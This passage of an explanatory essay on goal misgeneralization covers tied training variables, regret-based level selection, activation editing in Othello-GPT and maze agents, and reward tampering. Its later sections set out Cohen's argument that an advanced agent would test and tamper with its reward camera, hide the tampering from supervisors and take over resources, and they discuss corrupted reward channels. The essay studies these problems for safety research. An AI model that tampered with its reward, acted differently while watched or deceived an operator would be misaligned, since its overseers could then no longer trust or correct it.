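In a tie-breaking episode, the two goals must give different values. In a distinguishing level, it must also be possible for pursuing the proxy to reduce the agent's true reward. For example, a level with the cheese behind a solid wall is not distinguishing, even if the cheese is far from the corner, because every policy gets zero true reward whether or not it goes to the corner.

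Let α be the share of *C*-distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training, when the agent is in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Let ε be the training tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average return a policy may fall and still count as good enough. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy goal in use and satisfies both

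*V*(π; training) ≥ max *V*(training) − ε

*V*(π; use) < max *V*(use) − β*C*.

The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy. As with the 100 marked chess games, the policy loses return only in the distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each of them, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels.

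Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and the best possible average return is 0.95. The proxy policy gets at least 0.94 in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of levels in use are distinguishing and *C* = 0.5, the policy falls more than 0.45 short of the best possible return. If that return is still 0.95, the policy gets less than 0.50.

The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover. The tolerance is also hard to measure, because usually nobody knows how far a trained network is from the best possible policy.

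### Training on the levels with the most regret

Averages hide rare failures, so the researchers considered a different training objective. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the return that the policy gets:

*G*(π; θ) = max_π′ *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ).

Under minimax expected regret, the best policy is the one with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the worst mix of levels for it. A mouse that goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. But if its regret is 0.5 on even one possible level, the adversary can choose that level every time, so the policy's worst-case regret is at least 0.5, however rare the level was in the original training data.

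Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the best on this measure satisfies

*V*(π; use) ≥ max *V*(use) − ε

for every mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. A policy that can see which level it is in could play each one perfectly and have no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε under any mix, including the mix it meets in use. The guarantee weakens when the policy can't see everything about the level, because it may then be impossible to play every level well.

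The researchers also tried an adversary that looked for low return instead of high regret. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels it stored had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels. The agents got so little reward from these levels that they failed even in ordinary ones.

### Results in three mazes

The researchers tested ordinary training and adversarial selection in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. The table's last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary random sampling stopped producing the wrong goal.

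| Game | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10% |

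Below these shares, the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they were still skilled. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply generally.

Training in the corner maze ran 256 copies of the game at once for about 6,100 rounds. If each copy got a new level in each round, the agent saw about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, roughly 16,000 of these were distinguishing levels, which still wasn't enough for the agent to learn the intended goal. Longer training helped a little in the dish maze. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped choosing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring them up to the performance that most of the adversarial methods reached within 200 million.

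The dish maze also allowed a direct test of inductive bias. The network's input was a stack of grids, one of which showed the cheese. In the main experiments, the researchers included six identical grids for the dish to make it easier to learn. When they used only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies made training much more likely to produce the wrong goal. This effect is in the same direction as in the linear model above, where six equally strong copies would together contribute six times as much to the score as the single cheese grid.

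The researchers tried two ways of choosing levels adversarially. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for repeated training. ACCEL also makes small edits to the levels it keeps, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so it can turn one useful level into many.

Both usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods learned the right goal at a share of 1%, and some learned it at lower shares. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three games at every share above zero. This calculation requires knowing the best possible return in each level, which the researchers could work out for these small mazes.

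Without that knowledge, they used the highest return any policy had achieved so far in the level. This worked poorly in keys and chests, where policies rarely achieve high returns in distinguishing levels by chance. A level can then appear to have little regret only because no agent has played it well yet. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse in keys and chests than random sampling.

### When there is nothing to select

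Adversarial selection amplifies disagreement that already exists among the available levels. If every level is non-distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero regret in all of them:

*G*(π; θ) = 0 for every available θ.

The proxy then gives the adversary no basis for choosing one level over another. Theorem 2 still holds for mixes of the available levels, but it doesn't cover levels outside that set.

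In the experiments at a share of zero, none of the original training levels distinguished the two goals. ACCEL's usual edits changed the walls and the starting point but left the cheese in the corner, so they could not create a distinguishing level. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere in the maze, the edits created distinguishing levels, and ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal.

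The kind of disagreement matters as well. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had cheese only within a limited area around the corner, but the agents were later tested with cheese anywhere. Random sampling did poorly whatever the size of the area, while the adversarial methods succeeded in some cases.

### Learning several solutions and choosing later

Another approach is to keep more than one solution. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents DivDis, a two-stage method for labelled data that several rules fit equally well. The first stage uses unlabelled examples from the new setting to help learn a set of different rules that all fit the labels. The second stage uses a few labels from that setting to choose among them. DivDis did substantially better than earlier methods when the original data gave little basis for choosing one rule over another.

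Suppose a program must recognize won chess games, and its input includes both the final board and a byte recording the result. In the training data the two always agree, so DivDis might learn one rule that uses the board and another that uses the byte. If someone then supplies unlabelled examples in which the byte is wrong, the two rules disagree on them, and one correct label is enough to pick the board rule. If each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, a majority vote of three labels has a 97.2% chance of picking the board rule.

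DivDis needs far fewer labels than training on a large share of distinguishing examples. But the new examples must include some that the learned rules label differently, and one of those rules must be the right one. DivDis also learns to classify fixed examples, whereas an agent's policy affects which situations it meets, so keeping and comparing several policies would take more work.

Brown and Young try to predict which goal an agent will learn, without changing how it trains. Their method represents an agent's preferences as a few numbers and simulates how training would change them, given the sequence of goals and any distracting objects. It predicted the agents' choices with good accuracy, including for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. But to fit it, they needed agents whose preferences they had already tested on separated features. The method could help with a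 new tied task only if the task's features resemble ones that researchers have separated before.

### A board and its register

A chess network's input might include a register that changes to 1 when the program delivers checkmate. Reading the register takes little more than one weight, far less than recognizing checkmate from the board. The experiments with matching features suggest that the network would probably rely on the register, especially if the input contains several copies of it. A critic trained this way might give a high value to a position where the register is 1 but there is no checkmate. It is less certain whether the actor would try to reach such a position, because the CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different things from the same training.

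The maze results also suggest that a handful of games with a false register would not be enough. The maze shares of 1% and 10% would mean 10,000 and 100,000 games in a million, compared with 100 in the earlier chess example. These shares come from small mazes and may be quite different for chess. A designer who can generate false registers could use adversarial selection and might need far fewer, provided the network can detect when the register is wrong.

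Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions that are easy to satisfy in a maze but harder for a register. The first is that designers can train the agent on levels that distinguish the tied goals once they have found such levels. Moving the cheese takes one line of code. Writing a false value to a chess register is also simple when the designers control the software, but they have to know that the register exists, that it is visible to the network, and how it might become wrong. Games in which the register falsely shows a win may not teach the network much about a register that is frozen or updates late.

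The second assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. In the cheese mazes, the reward came from the cheese wherever it was. If the chess software instead reads the reward from the register, a game with a false 1 rewards the program for a win it never had. Adversarial selection would make this worse, because it calculates regret from the same reward. A program that played honestly would appear to have high regret in the games where it could have set the register to 1, and the adversary would select those games for further training.

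## Maze and board-game networks: separating tied variables by editing activations

Mazes with displaced cheese and games with a false register separate two tied variables in the data. Researchers can also separate them inside a trained network by editing its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. This leaves the network's weights unchanged.

### Activations, probes and edits

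Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with the input.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether a square is empty, from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of activations, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer. Nanda warns in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a probe may find information the network does not use, and that a powerful one may even compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

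In tied data, the chess byte always matches the result, so a probe for the win and a probe for the byte get identical labels and end up as the same probe. That probe would appear to find the byte even in a network that had never been exposed to it.

*Activation editing* means changing some activations while the network is processing an input, then letting the remaining layers finish the computation. Suppose one part of the activations, *u*, represents checkmate on the board, and another part, *v*, represents a register that reports checkmate. The rest of the network computes an output *g*(*u*, *v*). In tied training, the network computes only *g*(0, 0) and *g*(1, 1). An edit lets researchers compute *g*(1, 0) and *g*(0, 1), which correspond to the two empty cells in the table of chess games. This works only if *u* and *v* are separate, because if the network uses one number for both, no edit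 can change one without changing the other.

### Othello-GPT: the same moves, a different board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The moves so far determine the board position. A program that predicts legal moves could therefore rely on patterns in the list of moves or work out the position.

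In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as E6, and not the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Another copy, trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, had an error rate of 0.02% on games outside its training data, so it had not simply memorized games.

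The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with more than 25% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time.

To test whether the network used this information, they edited one square at a time:

1. They gave the network a partial game and chose a square, for example one with a white disc that they wanted to turn black.
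2. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations, rather than the weights, until the probe reported the new colour.
3. They let the next layer run. It could partly restore the old board, because it also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in each of the last five layers.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

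The researchers edited activations to represent 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. The unreachable boards are the harder test because no legal game could have provided an example of them. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. The list of moves had not changed, so the represented board must have influenced the predictions.

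### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes of Othello-GPT had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. The network predicts moves for both players, and it represents a disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. If an activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", the same black disc gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so a linear probe for "black" has no consistent pattern to fit. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

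The edit also became simpler. If *x* is the list of activations and *p* is the probe's direction for "mine", the researchers replaced *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*,

where α sets the size of the change. They made this addition at every layer. Flipping a disc in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The simpler method makes the result more convincing, since Nanda had worried that gradient descent on activations might push a network far from its normal operation.

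The network may also be able to predict moves without using its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the represented board still worked in a test on 1,000 late-game positions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

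Other studies support the main findings. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear edits affect predictions at certain layers, and that the network seems to develop and use its representation of the board about halfway through its layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models also learned the board's layout from Othello games.

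These edits separate the board from the list of moves, but not from a stored record of the board. The software that generated the games presumably kept each position in memory, and that memory would always have matched the board. The same edited activations could therefore be labelled "E6 is black" or "the memory for E6 holds the code for black". The first label is more natural because the network had no access to the memory, but the results from the probes and edits fit both labels equally well.

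### Steering the mouse with one activation

Othello-GPT predicts moves and does not try to win, so the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues are closer to the problem of tied goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one that had trained with cheese only in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

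The researchers analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. A formula based on three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese near the fork or the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter even after they accounted for walking distance, although only walking distance affects how soon the reward arrives.

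About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. A forum post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes how the researchers looked through the channels while moving the cheese around. By eye, they found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. One of these, channel 55, had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese.

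To check what these channels carried, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would have been near zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so the eleven channels mostly track the cheese but also carry something else.

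The researchers then set one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The mouse was harder to redirect to places far from the route between its starting point and the top right corner.

They measured this with the probability that the mouse takes the shortest path to a target, adjusted for the path's length. For a path of *t* steps, where π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) is the probability of the correct move at step *i*, the measure is

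*P* = [π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]^(1/*t*).

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.695 per move, the mouse completes a ten-step path without a mistake or a pause only about 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), although it may still arrive by a less direct route. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

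### Does the edit change a goal or a perception?

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without it. They computed the vector with the mouse at its starting point, then subtracted it from the activations wherever the mouse was in the maze. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. The same vector worked in other mazes if the cheese was in nearly the same place. Adding the vector had no effect.

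This pattern suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location, since a change in how much the network values cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The edit to channel 55 can similarly be read as moving the place where the network represents cheese, which the mouse then approaches because it already tends to approach cheese. Both edits show that the cheese's location drives behaviour, but neither gives the network a new goal.

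The researchers computed a similar "top-right vector" by comparing the original maze with a version that had an open path further into the corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Training with the cheese near the corner had therefore produced a network that responds to both the cheese and the corner, and the maze's layout affects which has the stronger effect.

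### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning method. Earlier work had found that the network often paused before acting and solved more levels when given extra time to process the first picture.

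Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and identified 59, which they call path channels, that hold the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and cancel it. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

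Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path channels.

The researchers also edited channels to change the move the agent was about to make. For box movement, edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and edits based on probes succeeded 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but did not control it.

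This network also has two tied rules. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter routes earn more. The network extends each path by a few squares at a time and chooses the one that connects to a target first. That path is usually the shortest, though the path channels do not represent length. "Take the shortest route" and "take the route that connects first" therefore nearly always led to the same choice. The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to separate the two rules, and got the agent to take the longer of two routes.

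They argue that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues set the aim of reliably telling whether a network is an optimizer and "what its true goal is". They claim to identify the network's plans and its model of how moves change the game, but only "sort of a value function". The evidence for the plan is strong, but the evidence about the goal is weaker because nobody separated putting a box on a target from other events that always accompany it, such as the change in the picture.

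### What a successful edit establishes

A successful edit shows that a variable represented in the network drives its behaviour with its current weights and in the situations tested. The change in behaviour has to match the edit, because almost any large disturbance will change what a network does. Adding random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector made the mouse behave somewhat incoherently. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the predictions became the legal moves on the edited board, which would be very unlikely by accident.

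A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Several channels in the maze network encode the cheese's location, so an edit to one may fail because the others still hold the original value.

Editing also can't show how a network would treat a variable it does not represent. For example, an AlphaZero-style network has no separate activation for the chess byte, so its response to edits to the board would not show whether it would rely on a register if the designers later added one to its input.

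If the new register matches the result in every game, further training may also make the network rely on the register instead of the board. The board might keep some influence, as first goals did for Brown and Young's agents, but an edit made before this training could not measure how much.

### A proposed test of board against register

To compare the two, researchers would need a chess network that represents both and can tell them apart. Suppose the network gives every legal move a score and usually plays the move with the highest one. It also makes two predictions for each move: whether it will give checkmate, and whether the register will hold 1 afterwards. The experiment would have five stages:

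1. The network learns to make both predictions, without reward, in ordinary games and in games with a visible mark. In the marked games, checkmate does not affect the register. Instead, the register changes to 1 when a piece lands on a highlighted square.
2. The network trains for reward in ordinary games only, where the register always matches the board. It continues the unrewarded practice so that it does not forget the difference.
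3. The researchers stop all training. They use the marked games to train linear probes for *u*, "this move gives checkmate", and *v*, "this move sets the register to 1". Ordinary games would give both probes the same labels.
4. They check the edits in ordinary games. Raising *u* should change the checkmate prediction but not the register prediction, and the reverse for *v*. The network may infer the register from the checkmate in its later layers, in which case they must also hold *v* at its original value there.
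5. They choose a move that neither gives checkmate nor changes the register, and measure its score with neither part raised, with each part raised alone, and with both raised.

The result might look like this, with invented scores:

| | *v* unchanged | *v* raised |
|---|---|---|
| *u* unchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *u* raised | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Raising *u* adds 2.7 or 2.6 to the score, while raising *v* adds only 0.3 or 0.2, so this network would choose moves mainly for their predicted effect on the board. These edits change the predicted result of an action, unlike the edit to channel 55, so the changes in score measure how much each result affects the network's choice of move.

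The researchers should also measure the score of a real checkmate. If it is 3.4, raising both parts reproduces about 91% of the gap between a real checkmate and the ordinary move (2.9 of 3.2 points). A much smaller share would suggest they had missed other copies of the information. They should repeat the test with random edits of the same size, in many positions, and on networks trained from different starting weights.

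Researchers could more simply let the network play the marked games and check whether it plays for checkmate or the highlighted square. But the mark is part of the network's input and may change how it plays. The edits test its choices in ordinary games, the only kind in which it received reward. The conclusion would be more convincing if both methods gave the same result. After any further training, the researchers would have to repeat the last three stages, because the network might represent the board and the register differently or give them different weight.

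## A number on a box: why the record that supplies the reward is a special case

Designers can put a false value in a chess register and still reward the program according to the board, but they can't do this with the record that the training software reads the reward from, because the program would then receive a false reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) work out what an advanced agent would conclude about such a record if it could experiment with it.

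### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

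Cohen deliberately makes the box infallible to rule out a poor measure of what people want as the cause of a bad outcome. Any problem must then come from the way the number reaches the agent.

Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well:

- the box hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box;
- the camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Cohen calls the box model distal and the camera model proximal, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. The two models agree as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. In the chess example, two objectives that an observer might attribute to a program fit equally well. Here the agent itself considers both models and can look for evidence to decide between them.

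### The calculation

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability *w*(*h*) and revises it in the light of its observations *D*. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use the standard rule:

*w*(*h* | *D*) = *w*(*h*) *P*(*D* | *h*) / Σ_h′ *w*(*h*′) *P*(*D* | *h*′).

For two hypotheses, it is easier to work with the odds:

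*w*(camera | *D*) / *w*(box | *D*) = [*w*(camera) / *w*(box)] × [*P*(*D* | camera) / *P*(*D* | box)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. As long as the box and the camera agree, both hypotheses give every reward the same probability, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An agent that begins 90% confident in the box hypothesis is still 90% confident after a million rewards.

Now the agent holds a card in front of the camera. The box shows 0.3, the card shows 0.8, and the agent receives a reward of 0.8. To allow for misreadings, suppose each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.99 to the number it predicts and 0.01 to the other. The likelihood ratio is then 99, so the odds for the camera hypothesis go from 1:9 to 99:9, or 11:1.

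| Evidence so far | Box hypothesis | Camera hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| A million ordinary rewards | 90% | 10% |
| The same, plus one card | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| The same, plus two cards | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Apart from misreadings, the experiment could not have had the other result, because the system delivers whatever the camera reads. The same reasoning applies to every link between the box and the agent. Let *x*₁ be the number on the box, *x*₂ the number the camera sees, *x*₃ the number the program reads in the picture, and *x*₄ the number in the memory cell that the learning algorithm uses. The reward is *x*₄. If something interferes between *x*₁ and *x*₂, the hypothesis that reward equals *x*₁ is ruled out and the other three remain possible. If something interferes between *x*₃ and *x*₄, only the hypothesis about *x*₄ remains. Interference can therefore only move probability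 towards later numbers in the chain, and the hypothesis about the last one never makes a wrong prediction. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the conclusion that the reward itself was the point.

### When would an agent hold up the card?

Cohen's argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
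2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin by regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its available actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would let it take over the world.
6. A much more capable agent will probably beat a less capable one if winning is possible.

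The first four lead the agent to test the camera. The other two lead to the alarming conclusion, summarized in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. Cohen reasons that people would switch off an agent they caught covering the camera, so covering it benefits the agent only if they can't intervene. Unlike the argument about the card, this part depends on strong claims about what an agent could achieve in the world.

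A small calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and a card showing 1 would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true. One test settles the question and costs at most one step's reward. If *p* is the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis and *n* is the number of steps it has left, testing pays when

0.4 *p* *n* > 0.6, or *n* > 1.5 / *p*.

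The agent needs more than 15 remaining steps if *p* = 0.1, and more than 1.5 billion if *p* is one in a billion.

Cohen thinks assumption 3 fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it, and a process inside the computer that evaluates the game. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior, 30 extra bits reduce the odds to about one in a billion (2⁻³⁰). A chess program would also have trouble finding pawn moves that distinguish the two hypotheses. But an agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras already has most of the longer description, so the camera hypothesis adds few bits.

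Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter try to design a setup in which some of these assumptions fail. Their theoretical agent shares a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, so any change it caused outside the room would come too late to affect that reward. It also assigns a lower prior to world-models that need more memory. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a later version, defines a world-model as benign, roughly, if it does not represent an episode's rewards as depending on events outside the room that the episode's actions cause.

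If accurate models that are not benign need more memory than a true one, a severe enough penalty on memory means the agent almost certainly settles on benign models in the end. The evidence offered for this assumption is modest. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. The sealed room removes the agent's reason to seize power outside, but the agent can still gain by persuading the operator that a wrong answer is right, which would make the operator's rating a false record.

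### Three steps with the chess byte

When the software rewards the board, it has to store that reward somewhere too, and the problem returns:

1. **The designers falsify the result byte and reward the board.** In some lost games, the result byte holds 1 but the software examines the board and gives a reward of 0. This counts against the hypothesis that reward follows the result byte.
2. **The software stores the reward.** Having examined the board, it puts a 1 or a 0 in a second place, the reward byte, where the training procedure can read it. The reward byte matched the board in every game, including those with a false result byte, so the board now has a tie with this byte instead.
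3. **The designers falsify the reward byte.** If training still reads it, a lost game in which it holds 1 earns a reward of 1. If training reads a corrected value from somewhere else, that place is now the reward byte, and step 2 applies again.

| Game | Board | Result byte | Reward byte | Reward | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win | won | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| False result byte | lost | 1 | 0 | 0 | the result byte |
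| False reward byte | lost | 0 | 1 | 1 | the board and the result byte |

Reward therefore can't count as evidence against the record that supplies it. Designers can use reward to distinguish the board from any other record, but when the board and this record disagree, the reward favours the record.

To get round this, an interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal to tell it so, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward equals what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which fits all the data again. This version is slightly more complicated, and Cohen would like to see research on whether enough such complications could stop an agent from considering the hypothesis at all. That approach would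 rely on inductive bias, because the rewards would still fit both hypotheses.

Punishing an agent for covering the camera has the same limit. If a supervisor catches the agent and enters a reward of 0, the agent may learn not to cover the camera while the supervisor is watching. But an agent that cares only about the recorded number would learn this as readily as one that cares about the box.

The limit also applies to the cheese mazes. Each time the mouse reached the cheese, the training software stored a number, and neither event happened without the other in any level. This hardly matters for a mouse that can neither observe nor change the number. It would matter more for an agent that knew how its training software worked and had access to the computer.

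### What an agent can learn from rewards that may be wrong

An agent could treat its reward as evidence of what the designers want and allow for errors in it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove limits on how well this can work. In their model, each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1. The agent observes

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)),

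where the corruption function *C*ₛ can change the reward in a different way in each state. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

Their first theorem covers an agent that can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption. For every possible world there is a mirror world, in which the true reward is 1 − *R*(*s*) and the corruption function is *C*ₛ(1 − *x*). The observed reward there is

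*C*ₛ(1 − (1 − *R*(*s*))) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)),

exactly as in the original. The agent sees the same things in both worlds and so behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. Either both readings are right, or both are wrong and the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 for baking. If the robot spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower and bakes for the rest, it earns a true reward of 70 in the first case and 30 in the second. The most it can guarantee is 50, by dividing its time equally. In general, any policy's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any policy could have.

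This tie is harder to break than the one between the box and the camera. Putting a card in front of the camera shows which link determines the observed reward, but not whether the designers care about that link, and no further observation of reward could settle that.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that corruption is limited. Designers guarantee that some states are safe, perhaps those where the robot is back in the laboratory, and at most *q* of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Even so, in some sets of environments an agent does almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, its average regret can approach 0.9 per step.

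This holds for an agent that maximizes observed reward and, for almost any prior, for an agent that tries to maximize true reward. After exploring, the second agent stays in the state it judges best. In another environment with identical observations, that state is nearly worthless and the best state looks like the worst. This can happen when only two states are corrupt.

Learning becomes possible if the agent can find out about a state's reward while in a different state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken. With *decoupled* feedback, it can learn about the shower from other states, for example through a person's evaluation or a story.

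Suppose an ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in another, and at most one of the two states is corrupt. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If a decoupled agent is told in each state that the two rewards are 0 and 1, it knows this is correct, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

The theorem for the general case requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. A safe state has the same role as a trusted measurement, a reading that designers have made sure is correct. With more than 2*q* states, at most *q* reports are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. When every state meets one of these conditions, the agent can learn the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret falls towards zero. Decoupled approval, which collects feedback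 on actions chosen separately from the ones the agent takes, is a partial solution based on this idea.

These conditions add information that the reward does not contain. Somebody has to know that the safe states are safe, or that no more than *q* states are corrupt, and the agent's beliefs have to include this from the start. If every source could be wrong in the same way, the mirror argument applies to decoupled feedback too.

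Designers can also change what an agent maximizes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish tampering with the program that computes reward, with the feedback that trains this program, and with the program's input. Holding a card before the camera is the third kind, as is their example of an agent that glues a picture to its camera. They doubt that locks or encryption would stop a sufficiently capable agent, so they look for objectives that give it no incentive to tamper. They find some that remove the incentive to tamper with the program that computes reward, but a trained network may not learn the objective its designers specified.

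### Does a trained network pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not pursue reward, and he defends the claim in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent can become very good at earning reward without ever representing or wanting it.

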